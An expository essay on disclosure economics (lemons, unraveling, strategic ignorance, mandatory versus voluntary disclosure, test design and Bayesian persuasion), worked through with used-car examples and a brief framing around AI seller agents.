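# When sellers avoid learning about defects: disclosure duties, seller-designed tests and AI seller agents

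## What buyers infer when a seller says nothing

Strategic ignorance means choosing not to learn something because knowing it would be a disadvantage, for instance because the law would then require its disclosure. A seller who never looks for defects can truthfully say they know of none, and avoids having to reveal, repair or conceal any they would have found. Economists have studied this choice since the 1980s as part of the theory of disclosure, which deals with what sellers reveal about quality and what buyers infer from what sellers leave out. The same problem arises with seller agents, AI systems that list, describe, negotiate or sell on behalf of a person or firm, because whoever sets up such an agent can influence what it finds out.

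Suppose buyers value a used car at $10,000 if it is sound and $4,000 if it has a certain fault. Three in ten such cars have the fault, so the average car is worth 0.7 × $10,000 + 0.3 × $4,000 = $8,200. An inspection that would reveal the fault costs $500 and a repair costs $2,000, but these costs matter only once the owner can choose whether to inspect. If the owner advertises the car and says nothing about its condition, a buyer who can infer nothing from the silence should pay up to $8,200. Usually, though, the buyer can infer something, and how much depends on what the owner could have said instead.

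### The market for lemons

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970), named after the American word for a bad car, analyzes sales in which the owner knows the car's condition but cannot prove it. Buyers cannot tell good cars from bad, so all cars sell at one price. If owners of sound cars will not accept less than $9,000 and buyers offer $8,200, the sound cars leave the market. Buyers then realize that only faulty cars remain, and the price drops to $4,000.

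The damage can be worse when quality has many grades. Akerlof assumed that quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2 and that buyers value every car at 1.5 times its worth to its owner, so every sale would benefit both sides. But at any price p, only owners who value their cars at p or less will sell. The average car on offer is then worth p/2 to its owner and 3p/4 to a buyer. Since that is less than p, buyers won't pay the price and no cars are sold.

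The market doesn't always collapse when buyers can't tell good cars from lemons. Autor's MIT lecture notes, *Private Information, Adverse Selection and Market Failure* (2004), give an example in which a good car is worth $2,000 to buyers and $1,600 to its owner, while a lemon is worth $1,000 to buyers and $800 to its owner. Good cars stay on the market as long as lemons make up no more than 40% of the total. Above that share, the average car is worth less than $1,600 to buyers, so owners of good cars won't sell.

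### Verifiable information and unraveling

Any owner in Akerlof's market can say that their car runs beautifully, so buyers ignore such claims. A signed inspection report is verifiable information, meaning that the owner can withhold it but cannot fake it. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gave the weight of a diamond and the number of oranges in a box as examples. Anyone can check these after the sale, so the seller can back the statement with a guarantee. Nobody can check a doctor's claim to be the best in the world this way. Grossman thought that the quality of a used car is often hard to verify too, because proving how the last owner drove, or commissioning an objective inspection, may cost too much. He argued that a warranty against breakdown can then substitute for disclosure. For now, we assume that the owner already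 has a report and can show it for free.

Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each seller knows their item's quality and can prove it. Sellers may stay silent but may not lie, and they will sell at whatever price they can get. Buyers pay what they expect the item to be worth. The important number is the silence price, the amount buyers will pay when the seller discloses nothing.

Suppose at first that no seller discloses. Buyers expect average quality and pay 50. A seller with quality 80 can get 80 by proving it, and every other seller above 50 also gains by disclosing. Once they do, buyers infer that the remaining silent sellers have quality between 0 and 50, so the price they will pay a silent seller falls to 25. Sellers between 25 and 50 then want to disclose too, the price falls to 12.5, and so on towards 0. Only the seller with the lowest quality gains nothing by disclosing.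 Economists call this process unraveling.

The rounds are a way of thinking through the argument and don't have to take place. Grossman reached the same conclusion in one step, using the example of a box that might hold anywhere from 0 to 100 apples. If the seller says it holds at least six, the buyer should conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. By the same reasoning, the buyer should conclude that a seller who says nothing has an empty box. This argument doesn't require the buyer to have past experience with the seller or the seller to have competitors. Grossman was mainly interested in monopolists, who he expected would have the greatest incentive to mislead.

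Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman who holds several pieces of data and can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. The salesman can always disclose everything, so whatever he reports must leave the buyer with an estimate of quality at least as high as full disclosure would. A buyer with correct expectations is right on average, so if the estimates are never too low, they can never be too high either. The buyer assumes that anything the salesman holds back is bad for the product, an attitude Milgrom called "extreme skepticism".

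In the car example, unraveling takes one step. An owner with a clean report shows it and gets $10,000. Buyers infer that an owner who shows nothing has a bad report, so the price of a car sold without a report falls from $8,200 to $4,000, the price of a car known to be faulty. Autor calls this roughly the inverse of Akerlof's lemons result, because good cars lower the price of bad ones rather than the other way around. The results differ because owners here can prove quality credibly and cheaply.

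Grossman concluded that if lying is illegal and unraveling is complete, a law requiring sellers to volunteer facts adds nothing, because buyers already learn everything sellers know.

### What the argument assumes

That strong conclusion depends on strong assumptions. Buyers must know that the seller is informed, believe what the seller discloses, and draw the right inference when the seller says nothing. Disclosure must also cost nothing. Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a review of the field, list several more assumptions, including that everyone ranks products along the same single dimension of quality and that buyers know how quality varies across the market. They also note that voluntary disclosure is incomplete in many real markets. Restaurants, for example, usually did not show customers their hygiene reports until regulation forced them to.

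Suppose disclosure costs 10 on the scale from 0 to 100, and let t be the quality of the seller who is just willing to pay it. Everyone below t stays silent, and the silence price is their average, t/2. The seller at t is indifferent when t − 10 = t/2, which gives t = 20. So sellers below 20 stay silent and receive 10. This is a fairly mild failure, because the small cost silences only the bottom fifth of sellers. A cost need not prevent unraveling. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, proved that full disclosure remains a possible equilibrium as long as the cost never exceeds the value of the thing for sale. In this example, the cost exceeds that value for every seller below 10.

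The assumption that buyers draw the right inference from silence is weaker. A buyer who assumes a silent seller's product is of average quality will keep offering 50, and sellers whose products are worth less than 50 will accept. People in laboratory markets make this kind of error. Even buyers who reason perfectly may lack the facts they need. If they don't know how much quality varies, they can't work out the worst case, and disclosure may frighten them away from the product altogether. Dranove and Jin use this to explain why no cigarette maker wanted to discuss long-term harm, even if some brands were less harmful than others.

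The prediction that sellers will disclose everything also assumes that someone in any silent group would gain by disclosing. In a car market, an owner whose car is better than the others in the group gains, because buyers pay what they believe the car is worth. In *From Design to Disclosure*, Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024) showed that when nobody gains, a wide range of outcomes can persist, from full disclosure to none. For example, a shopper who proves to a monopolist exactly how much she values a product gains nothing, because the monopolist can charge her that amount.

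### When the seller might know nothing

The assumption that matters most for strategic ignorance is that buyers know the seller is informed. Milgrom's model in effect lets the buyer verify a statement such as "I have reported everything I know". He suggested, but did not pursue, an alternative in which the amount of data the salesman has varies and the buyer cannot check it.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, developed a theory along these lines to explain why company managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without harming the business. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, extended the analysis. In these models the manager sometimes has no information and cannot prove it, so a manager with bad news can pretend to have none. The car owner is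 in the same position. A report can prove that the car has a fault, but it is hard to imagine a document proving that the owner never had it inspected.

Return to the scale from 0 to 100, and suppose that each seller is informed with probability 3/4. Call the silence price P. An informed seller discloses if their quality is above P and otherwise stays silent. Buyers who meet a silent seller are therefore looking at a mixture:

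- uninformed sellers, who make up 1/4 of all sellers and have an average quality of 50;
- informed sellers with quality below P, who make up 3/4 × P/100 of all sellers and have an average quality of P/2.

The silence price has to equal the average quality of this mixture:

P = (1/4 × 50 + 3/4 × P/100 × P/2) / (1/4 + 3/4 × P/100)

Multiplying out and collecting terms gives 3P² + 200P − 10,000 = 0, whose only positive solution is P = 100/3, or about 33.3. Informed sellers whose goods are worth less than 33.3 stay silent, and buyers pay them 33.3.

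In a group of 1,200 sellers with these proportions, 300 are uninformed and 900 are informed. A third of the informed sellers, or 300, have quality below 33.3 and stay silent, and their average quality is 16.7. The silent group is therefore half uninformed sellers averaging 50 and half informed sellers averaging 16.7, so its average is 33.3.

No other silence price would work. Payments across all sellers must average 50, the average value of the goods, and a higher silence price would push that average above 50 by paying silent sellers more and disclosing sellers no less.

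By the same head count, buyers break even, and sellers who hide bad news gain at the expense of those who really are uninformed. Each concealing seller receives on average 16.7 more than their product is worth, and each uninformed seller receives on average 16.7 less.

A small share of uninformed sellers is enough to produce this effect. If q is the share of sellers who are uninformed, the same calculation gives a silence price of 100√q/(1 + √q). With half of sellers uninformed, the price is about 41. With only one in a hundred uninformed, it is still about 9, so roughly the bottom 9% of informed sellers can stay silent and buyers can't tell them apart from the 1% who are uninformed. The price reaches 0, and unraveling is complete, only when buyers are certain that every seller is informed.

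In the car example, the probability that an owner is informed is still 3/4. The owners who stay silent are the uninformed (25% of all owners, with cars worth $8,200 on average) and the informed owners of faulty cars (75% × 30% = 22.5%, with cars worth $4,000). Their cars are worth about $6,210 on average, so that is the price buyers pay when an owner says nothing. An owner who knows about the fault and keeps quiet gets about $2,210 more than the car is worth.

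Bad news from another source can lead some of these sellers to disclose. If buyers learn, for example, that quality in this market runs only from 0 to 50, the price they pay a silent seller halves from 33.3 to 16.7. An informed seller with quality 30, who did better before the news by staying silent, now does better by disclosing. Jung and Kwon pointed out that a manager who responds to bad news by revealing that things are less bad than feared must have been withholding the information.

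Evidence from companies fits the general picture. Bertomeu and colleagues treat an uninformed manager as one for whom disclosure would be infinitely costly, so ignorance and ordinary expense are combined in a single hidden cost. In a sample of managers' earnings forecasts, they found a good deal of bad news, which models with one fixed disclosure cost would rule out, and they estimated that the hidden cost varies widely. The estimate doesn't show how often silent managers simply had nothing to report.

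### Two rules, and a choice the models leave out

All of the sellers so far have operated under voluntary disclosure, which allows a seller to stay silent about what it knows but not to lie. Mandatory disclosure requires a seller to reveal whatever it knows about quality, but doesn't require it to find anything out. The two rules lead to the same prices when unraveling is complete, but not when some sellers are uninformed. If everyone obeys a mandatory rule, informed sellers whose quality is below 33.3 must disclose it, so only the uninformed stay silent and the silence price rises to 50. For the car, it rises from about $6,210 to $8,200.

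This looks like a clear improvement, since other people's concealment no longer lowers the price an honest but uninformed owner gets. It also means an owner who knows of the fault gets $4,000 for a car that an owner unaware of it would sell for $8,200.

In the models of Dye and of Jung and Kwon, as set out here, that gap does no harm because sellers become informed by chance. But a real owner can decide whether to book the inspection. According to *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, a seller under a duty to disclose can escape liability either by disclosing the information it receives or by not acquiring any. Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, found that firms acquire more information when they are free to withhold bad results, and Matthews and Postlewaite had raised the same concern about mandatory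 rules in 1985. This raises the question of how the silence price, and what anyone learns about the car, change when the seller chooses whether to look.

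## Why a duty to disclose can stop a seller from testing

Suppose the car's owner starts out knowing no more than the buyers do, and can pay $500 for an inspection that is certain to find the fault if there is one. Buyers can't tell whether the owner has had the car inspected unless the owner shows them a report. The inspection is then a waste of money if the owner has to reveal the result, but almost unavoidable if the owner is allowed to hide it.

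*The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1984) shows that a duty to disclose can stop a seller from testing its product. In its model, as *Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé, 2023) describes it, the seller either runs a test that fully reveals quality and produces proof of it, or doesn't test at all. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* (Bar-Gill and Porat, 2017) adds that the test is free and that nobody can use the results to make the product more valuable. According to *How to Sell Hard Information* (Haghpanah, Ali and colleagues, 2020), the model has only one equilibrium under each disclosure rule, meaning one pattern of behavior and expectations that nobody gains by departing from. The seller tests and discloses everything if disclosure is voluntary, but doesn't test if it is mandatory.

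### The car under each rule

Under a duty to disclose, an owner who inspects has a 70% chance of selling for $10,000 and a 30% chance of selling for $4,000, which averages $8,200, or $7,700 after the $500 inspection fee. An owner who doesn't inspect has nothing to disclose and gets $8,200, the price buyers pay a silent seller when everyone obeys the duty, so the owner is $500 better off not inspecting.

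If the inspection were free, the owner would neither gain nor lose from it on average. The owner's payoff is just the sale price, and buyers pay what they expect the car to be worth, so the possible gain from a good report exactly offsets the possible loss from a bad one. Any fee, however small, therefore makes the owner better off not inspecting the car.

Now suppose the owner may stay silent about a bad report, and buyers believe that nobody inspects, so they pay $8,200 for a car sold without a report. An owner could secretly inspect, then show a clean report and get $10,000, or throw away a bad one and get $8,200. On average, the owner would get 0.7 × $10,000 + 0.3 × $8,200 − $500 = $8,960, which is $760 more than without inspecting. Every owner would therefore have a reason to inspect, so buyers could not keep believing that nobody does.

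Once buyers expect an inspection, they assume that a missing report is a bad one, and the silence price falls to $4,000. An owner who skips the inspection gets only that price, while an owner who inspects nets $7,700 on average. Owners therefore inspect, as buyers expected. An outcome in which only some owners inspect isn't stable either. If buyers expected that, the silence price would lie between $4,000 and $8,200, and at any price in that range an owner would still make more on average by inspecting.

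The more lenient rule therefore leaves the owner $500 poorer. Buyers pay on average what the cars are worth under both rules, so only the inspector gains. The owner loses from being allowed to hide bad news because buyers expect sellers to hide it and pay less when a seller discloses nothing.

This sharp contrast depends on a low inspection fee. When buyers expect no inspection, the most an owner can gain by secretly inspecting is 0.7 × ($10,000 − $8,200) = $1,260. If the fee is higher than that, owners won't inspect, and the buyers' expectation is correct. But if buyers expect every owner to inspect, that expectation is also correct as long as the fee is below 0.7 × ($10,000 − $4,000) = $4,200, because an owner will pay up to that much to avoid the $4,000 price buyers offer when an owner discloses nothing. With a $2,000 fee, for example, owners of the same cars keep $8,200 if buyers expect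 no inspection and net $6,200 on average if buyers expect one.

*Selling Evidence Bit by Bit* (Haghpanah, Lin and Siegel, 2026) gives an example with the same structure. A plot of land is worth 1 if it is stable enough to build on and 0 if it isn't, and it is stable with probability 3/4. The owner can secretly buy an engineer's report. If the engineer charges 3/4, which is the land's whole expected value, the owner may or may not buy the report, depending on whether builders expect one. The engineer can be sure of a sale only at a price below 3/4 × (1 − 3/4) = 3/16. *Disclosure of Product Quality Under Imperfect Information* (Golding, 1982), a working paper by a US Federal Trade Commission economist, had already found several possible levels of testing in a model illustrated with used-car dealers. Firms in that model never tested too little, and in some equilibria they tested too much.

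### If the owner could prove ignorance

The owner inspects under the voluntary rule only because buyers can't tell an owner who never looked from one who is hiding a bad report. Economists call testing hidden when buyers can't see which test the seller chose, or whether the seller ran one, and open when they can. If testing is open, buyers can see that the owner left the car uninspected, and they will pay $8,200 for it. Inspecting would again bring in $7,700 on average, because an owner who openly had the car inspected and then showed no report would get $4,000. So the owner stays ignorant under either rule when testing is open. In the model of Haghpanah and colleagues, too, a seller whom buyers could watch would skip the test and keep the asset's full average value.

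Sellers who haven't looked would therefore like to prove it. Polinsky and Shavell considered whether a firm could hire an independent auditor to certify that it has no test results, and assumed that it could not, because an auditor has no way of finding out what a firm knows. They admitted that this sits awkwardly with their other assumption, that the state can enforce a duty to disclose, which requires somebody to find out what firms know at least some of the time. Their answer was that the state can compel testimony under oath and issue subpoenas, and an auditor can't. (An AI seller agent that kept a full record of everything it looked up might be easier to audit than a person.)

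The owner could also tell buyers that nobody has inspected the car. Golding thought buyers would give this statement little weight. He argued that a firm that exaggerates its product's quality usually gets caught, but a firm that falsely claims not to know the quality rarely does, because it can always say it never ran the test.

Bar-Gill and Porat noticed that if the law effectively compels a truthful answer, a buyer can turn the voluntary rule into the mandatory one by asking, "Did you investigate and get bad news?" An owner who never inspected says no and gets $8,200, while an owner with a bad report has to admit it or give themselves away by dodging the question. They concluded that a right to stay silent is workable only if it includes a right to lie in answer to that question. If a voluntary rule forbids all lies, it gets the owner to inspect only if buyers have reason to doubt the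 owner's answer to this question. Buyers usually do, because the lie is so hard to catch.

### When somebody can use the result

So far the inspection has done nothing except move money around. Every buyer values the car in the same way, and nobody does anything differently after reading the report. Now bring in the $2,000 repair. Assume that it makes a faulty car as good as a sound one, that a mechanic has to find the fault before fixing it, and that only the owner can arrange all this. (If buyers could do it just as cheaply, they would pay more for an uninspected car in the first place.)

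Under the duty to disclose, an owner who inspects now gets $10,000 for a sound car. A faulty car also sells for $10,000 once repaired, which leaves $8,000 after the $2,000 repair. Inspecting therefore yields an average of 0.7 × $10,000 + 0.3 × $8,000 − $500 = $8,900, compared with $8,200 for not inspecting, so the owner inspects despite the duty. Repair adds $4,000 to the value of each faulty car. Three cars in ten are faulty, so the average gain is $1,200 per car, which is more than the $500 inspection fee.

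Buyers' dislike of risk can also make inspection worthwhile for a seller under the duty. In Golding's model, risk-averse consumers pay less for a product when they are less certain of its quality. If car buyers took $600 off the price of an uninspected car for this reason, it would sell for $7,600, and an owner under the duty would do better to inspect and net $7,700.

In *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, Shavell (1994) distinguished information that can raise the value of a thing from "mere foreknowledge". An owner who knows about a car's fault knows what price it will fetch, but this knowledge doesn't change what the car is worth. Shavell concluded that sellers who are allowed to keep quiet spend too much on acquiring information, and that a duty to disclose is socially desirable for sellers. He was more doubtful about imposing one on buyers, who may not look for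 useful information unless they can keep it to themselves.

The repairable car shows why the duty works well in this setting. Under the duty, the owner pays for the inspection whenever the fee is below $1,200, which is what the information is worth. Under voluntary disclosure, the owner inspects whenever the fee is below $1,260, and may inspect at much higher fees if buyers expect it. In that case, the owner receives $9,400 before the fee by inspecting and making any repair, but only $4,000 by staying silent, and so would pay up to $5,400 for information worth $1,200.

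Joseph Farrell had also observed, in a 1986 chapter on how robust unraveling is, that sellers have more reason to acquire information when they needn't disclose it. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* groups his model with those in which a seller with bad news can pass for one with no news. Polinsky and Shavell noted in their later article that neither Farrell nor Shavell had shown that the extra information could make society better off. It isn't obvious that it could, because a seller who is free to withhold bad news will hide some of what the extra testing finds.

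### Owners who already suspect a fault

Shavell assumed that seller and buyer are equally ignorant before any investigation. Bar-Gill and Porat objected that this is often untrue. Their example is a homeowner who, after ten years in a house, suspects water under the foundations and could hire a surveyor to find out. A car's owner may likewise have heard a noise that comes and goes.

Suppose an owner privately believes there is a 60% chance of a fault. Without the repair option, this owner can expect 0.4 × $10,000 + 0.6 × $4,000 = $6,400 from an inspected car, or $5,900 after the inspection fee. If buyers will pay $8,200 for an uninspected car, this owner expects to gain $2,300 by skipping the inspection, compared with $500 for an owner with average expectations. Even when the repair is available, the suspicious owner expects to net $8,300 from inspecting, just $100 more than from selling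 the car uninspected.

Buyers should therefore ask which owners would decline to inspect. Suppose a quarter of owners put the chance of a fault at 60%, the rest put it at 20%, and both estimates are accurate, so that 30% of all cars are faulty as before. There is a duty to disclose, and no repair. A confident owner can expect 0.8 × $10,000 + 0.2 × $4,000 = $8,800 from an inspected car, or $8,300 after the fee. This is more than the $8,200 that buyers would pay for an average car, so the confident owners inspect. Only the worried owners have no report, and buyers who work this out pay them $6,400. The worried owners still won't inspect, because they would expect only $5,900 after the fee.

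In this market, a refusal to inspect is evidence of a fault, and it raises the chance of one from 30% to 60%. The car may still be sound, so buyers who paid only $4,000 would be underpaying. Polinsky and Shavell similarly noted in a footnote that if firms differ in what they believe about their own products, consumers should expect more than average harm from a firm that hasn't tested. This also limits what an owner can gain by proving ignorance. Buyers can safely pay the average price only if they think the owner, when deciding not to inspect, knew no more than they did.

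The duty also no longer leads to the right amount of testing. The confident owners' inspections are a waste, since no one repairs anything and these owners inspect only to avoid being taken for worried ones. Bar-Gill and Porat found this kind of excessive testing under mandatory disclosure, but they also found too little testing. When a test is useful because it lets the seller fix a defect, the sellers with the most reason to investigate may avoid testing so that buyers take them for sellers with better property.

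A more expensive inspection shows how this could happen with the car. Let the fee be $1,500 and bring back the repair. A confident owner nets 0.8 × $10,000 + 0.2 × $8,000 − $1,500 = $8,100 by inspecting, and a worried owner nets $7,300. If buyers pay $8,200 for an uninspected car, neither will bother, and buyers are right to treat such a car as average. Yet an inspection of a worried owner's car would on average lead to $2,400 worth of improvement, for a fee of $1,500. The duty has discouraged the inspections most worth having. (Here again expectations matter. If buyers took every uninspected car for a worried owner's car and paid $6,400, both groups would inspect.)

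Letting sellers stay silent does not always work better than requiring disclosure. In Bar-Gill and Porat's basic model, only the buyer can make the repair, and sellers who are free to hide bad news hide the news that would prompt it. Mandatory disclosure does better in that model, even though it leads to both too much and too little testing. They then change the model in several ways that can make voluntary disclosure the better rule. If sellers can make repairs before the sale, more investigation can mean more repairs. If a buyer can act without knowing for certain, for example by treating a whole house for termites, a seller's silence may raise enough suspicion for the buyer to do so. And if inspection costs differ among sellers, those with poor assets can pass for sellers who didn't test because of the expense. A rule that encourages more testing makes this harder.

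### Firms that test despite the duty

Polinsky and Shavell studied a case in which sellers and buyers start out equally ignorant but buyers differ in how much they want the product. Each firm makes a different product, which does an expected amount of harm h to whoever uses it. A firm doesn't know its h at first but can learn it, and prove it, at a cost k that varies between firms. Consumers know how harm varies across products in general, but can't see a particular firm's h or k, or whether it has tested. In the version that matters here, firms don't have to compensate anyone for the harm. (Liability changes the comparison between the two rules.)

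Let π(h) be the profit a firm makes when consumers know the harm is h, leaving aside the cost of testing, and let E stand for an average over all products. Under a duty to disclose, consumers expect average harm from a silent firm, so it earns π(E(h)). A firm that tests earns π(h), whatever h turns out to be. The value of testing to the firm is therefore

E(π(h)) − π(E(h)),

and firms whose cost k is no higher than this will test.

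For the car without a repair, the corresponding figure is $8,200 − $8,200 = 0. In this model it is positive, because a firm can choose a new price and a new number of customers once it knows the harm. Suppose it raised its price by a dollar for each dollar that harm was below the average, and lowered it by a dollar for each dollar above. It would sell the same quantity every time, and its average price would equal the price it would have charged without testing, so its average profit would be unchanged. It can earn more by choosing the most profitable price for each level of harm. So some firms test even though they will have to publish bad results.

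If disclosure is voluntary, consumers have to work out how much harm to expect from a firm that discloses nothing. Call this E(h|N). A firm that has tested will disclose if its h is lower than E(h|N) and otherwise keep quiet. Testing now pays off only when the news is good, and its value to the firm is

g = ∫ [π(h) − π(E(h|N))] f(h) dh, taken from h = 0 to h = E(h|N),

where f(h) is the probability density of harm, which describes how common each level of harm is. What consumers expect from silence must in turn satisfy

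E(h|N) = q × E(h) + (1 − q) × E(h | h ≥ E(h|N)).

Here q is the share of silent firms that really are uninformed. The equation describes the same kind of mixture that set the silence price when sellers became informed by chance, except that q now depends on how many firms choose to test. If T(g) is the share of firms whose testing cost is at most g, and F is the share of products whose harm is below E(h|N), then

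q = (1 − T(g)) / [(1 − T(g)) + T(g) × (1 − F)].

Testing is worth more to a firm when disclosure is voluntary than when it is mandatory, for two reasons. A firm that tests can hide a bad result, and a firm that doesn't test earns less than it would under a duty to disclose, because consumers suspect that it tested and hid a bad result.

Society would sometimes benefit from more testing. Information about harm is useful here because good news attracts customers who should buy the product and bad news deters those who shouldn't. Firms usually receive only part of this benefit. When demand is a straight line, testing under a duty to disclose is worth exactly half as much to a firm as to society, so some firms skip tests whose value to society exceeds their cost. Voluntary disclosure leads firms to test more, but also lets them conceal bad results.

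Polinsky and Shavell constructed two examples, with a different rule producing higher welfare in each. In both, 90% of consumers value the product at 5 and the rest value it at 7, production costs nothing, and the harm is either 4 or 6. Testing costs 0.2 for half of the firms and 1 for the other half. The examples differ only in the probability that the harm is 6. Welfare in the table is the average per consumer, after subtracting harm and the cost of testing.

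| | 20% of products do harm of 6 | 75% of products do harm of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that test under the duty | Those with low costs | None |
| Firms that test under voluntary disclosure | Those with low costs | Those with low costs |
| Welfare under the duty | 0.79 | 0.150 |
| Welfare under voluntary disclosure | 0.70 | 0.163 |

In the first example, the same firms test under both rules, so letting them hide the results only does damage. Consumers who value the product at 5 buy it from firms that know it will cause harm of 6. In the second example, testing under a duty to disclose is worth 0.175 to a firm, slightly less than the 0.2 it would cost the low-cost firms, so they don't test. Under voluntary disclosure, testing is worth 0.218, so they do. When they find that the harm is only 4, they disclose it, and most consumers buy the product and benefit, whereas without that information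 they would not have bought it.

The rules differ by 0.09 in the first example and by little more than 0.01 in the second, but the examples show only that either result is possible. Polinsky and Shavell could not find a simple condition that a legislator could use to tell which case applies. They noted that if the government could directly control how much firms test, a duty to disclose would be the better rule, because it could no longer discourage testing.

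### Who keeps the gain

Shavell's earlier article favored the duty for sellers, but this later model leaves the question open. One difference is how much of the information's value the seller keeps. According to Bar-Gill and Porat, the earlier result relied on the seller having all the bargaining power. The owner of the repairable car has that power because competing buyers bid the price up to the car's full value. If the owner instead bargained with a single buyer and kept only a third of the $1,200 that an inspection adds on average, the owner's $400 share would not cover the $500 fee. The owner would leave the car uninspected, even though the inspection would add more value than the fee.

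In the model in Schweizer (2017), *Incentives to Acquire Information under Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure*, nobody can falsify information, but under voluntary disclosure a party who looked and found nothing can't credibly say so. When the party who acquires the information has all the bargaining power, voluntary disclosure in many situations leads them to spend more on acquiring it than is best for society. With less bargaining power, they don't necessarily overspend.

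Schweizer also found that when information directly benefits only the other party, the incentive to acquire it is stronger under a duty to disclose than under voluntary disclosure, the reverse of the usual order. Even under the duty, the incentive is too weak. An example might be a fact about a car that only its next driver could act on. Even in theory, then, a duty to disclose does not always discourage investigation.

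### Lost information or avoided waste

Critics of a duty to disclose can point to cases where it discourages tests that would have changed what people do. A worried owner never finds a fault that a $2,000 repair would have fixed, or a firm never learns that its product is safer than people fear. In those cases the duty is self-defeating, because requiring sellers to disclose what they learn gives them a reason not to learn it. The loss is also hard for an investigator to detect, because sellers who never tested have no hidden reports to find.

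Defenders of the duty can answer that much of the testing it prevents is not worth doing. With the unrepairable car, voluntary disclosure costs every owner $500 and leaves buyers no better or worse off. Haghpanah and colleagues showed that a testing company can take a large part of an asset's value in fees even though its tests create no value, because buyers are suspicious of sellers who disclose nothing, so sellers have to pay. They warned that the size and profits of the certification industry do not prove that certification does any good.

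Which side is right about a particular market depends mostly on whether anyone would act on the result and whether the seller would benefit enough to pay for the test. For used cars, the critics' worry seems to me too hasty as a general claim but quite serious in one case. Where a fault is cheap to fix and sellers are paid for fixing it, they have good reason to test even if they must disclose the result. The serious case is a market where inspections are so expensive that most honest owners skip them. Owners who already suspect a fault then gain the most from not testing, and buyers can't easily tell them from the rest.

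In nearly all of these models, the seller decides only whether to run a single test that reveals everything. Real sellers can often choose among several tests, and *Test Design* predicts that they will tend to pick simple pass/fail ones.

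## How sellers choose tests that reveal little

A seller who can choose among tests can do more than decide whether to look for defects. A mechanic can take an engine apart or drive the car around the block, and a short drive will often miss a fault that comes and goes. Economists use the term Bayesian persuasion for choosing in advance what a test will reveal, so as to influence a buyer who interprets the result correctly. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, showed that the seller can often gain even though the buyer knows which test the seller chose and why.

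"Bayesian Persuasion" gives the example of a prosecutor who must report everything an investigation finds but can choose what to investigate. Three in ten defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. An investigation that always reveals whether the defendant is guilty gets 30% of defendants convicted. An investigation that implicates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones gets 60% convicted. The judge knows how the investigation works but still convicts everyone it implicates, because half of them are guilty.

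### The car at a fixed price

The same thing can happen with the car if the price is fixed. Suppose a dealer lists it at $9,000 and wants to sell as often as possible. Tests are free, and buyers can see which one the dealer runs. A buyer will pay $9,000 only if the chance that the car is sound is at least 5/6, since 5/6 × $10,000 + 1/6 × $4,000 = $9,000.

Without a test, the chance that a car is sound is 70%, so nobody buys. With a test that always finds the fault, the dealer sells only the sound cars, which are 70% of the total. If the dealer instead uses a road test that every sound car passes, and makes it just short enough for 46.7% of faulty cars to pass too, then 70 sound cars and 14 faulty ones pass out of every 100. A car that has passed is sound with probability 70/84, which is exactly 5/6, so buyers accept it and the dealer sells 84% of the cars.

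Buyers break even overall, because they gain $1,000 on each of the 70 sound cars and lose $5,000 on each of the 14 faulty ones. Under the full test, they would have kept the $70,000 gain from the sound cars.

If the drive were a little shorter and 48% of faulty cars passed, the chance that a passing car is sound would drop below 5/6 and the dealer would sell nothing. Failing some sound cars wouldn't help either, because passing them would increase sales and make buyers more confident. So with the dealer's best test, a failed car is certainly faulty, and the buyer is indifferent between buying a passed car and walking away. Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that, with some technical exceptions, a seller's best test has both features.

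### Choosing beliefs instead of tests

If a buyer reasons correctly, their possible beliefs after a test, weighted by how likely each one is, must average to their belief before it. In the example, 84% of cars leave the buyer 5/6 sure that the car is sound, and 16% leave the buyer certain that it isn't. The average is 0.84 × 5/6 + 0.16 × 0 = 0.7, the probability the buyer gave before the test. Kamenica and Gentzkow showed that this is the only restriction, because some test will produce any set of beliefs with the right average. A seller can therefore choose the beliefs it wants the buyer to hold, within that limit, and then design a test that produces them.

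This lets economists find the best test with a graph, using a method called concavification. The horizontal axis shows the buyer's belief that the car is sound, and the vertical axis shows the dealer's chance of a sale. The graph is flat at 0 until the belief reaches 5/6, then jumps to 1. Economists then draw the lowest line that never falls below the graph and never bends upward. This line rises straight from 0 to 1 as the belief goes from 0 to 5/6, then stays at 1. At a belief of 0.7, its height is 0.7 × 1.2 = 0.84, which is the highest chance of a sale the dealer can achieve with any test. The best test produces the beliefs at the two ends of the sloping part, 0 and 5/6.

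The shape of the graph also shows how much a seller will want to reveal. If the graph never bends upward, the new line matches it and the seller can't do better than revealing nothing. If it curves upward everywhere, the seller does best by revealing everything. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2013) extended the method to tests that cost money, as long as the cost is proportional to how much uncertainty the test is expected to remove.

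### When the price follows the buyer's belief

In the earlier sections, buyers bid the price up to what they expected the car to be worth. With such buyers, the graph is a straight line from $4,000 to $10,000, and concavification leaves it unchanged. Using the road test, the dealer would sell 84% of cars for $9,000 and the rest for $4,000, an average of $8,200. The dealer would get the same average with the full test or with no test.

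The difference depends on whether buyers keep any surplus. At the fixed price, a buyer who knew that a car was sound would pay $9,000 for something worth $10,000. The dealer can use up that $1,000 surplus by mixing in faulty cars. When buyers already pay full value, each faulty car that passes the test lowers the price of all the cars that pass, which exactly offsets the seller's gain from passing it.

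Some sellers do gain from revealing more. Agrawal, Feng and Tang (2026), in *Simple and Robust Quality Disclosure*, studied a platform that attaches quality badges to products whose sellers then set new prices. Buyers differ in how much they care about quality. The seller's revenue rises at an increasing rate with expected quality, because a seller that knows more can choose a better price. Some of Polinsky and Shavell's firms tested despite a duty to disclose for the same reason. Full disclosure is therefore best for revenue in this setting, but five tiers based on rank, such as the top 10% of sellers, can guarantee at least 91.71% of that revenue whatever the market looks like. Tiers based on fixed levels of quality can't guarantee more than half, however many there are.

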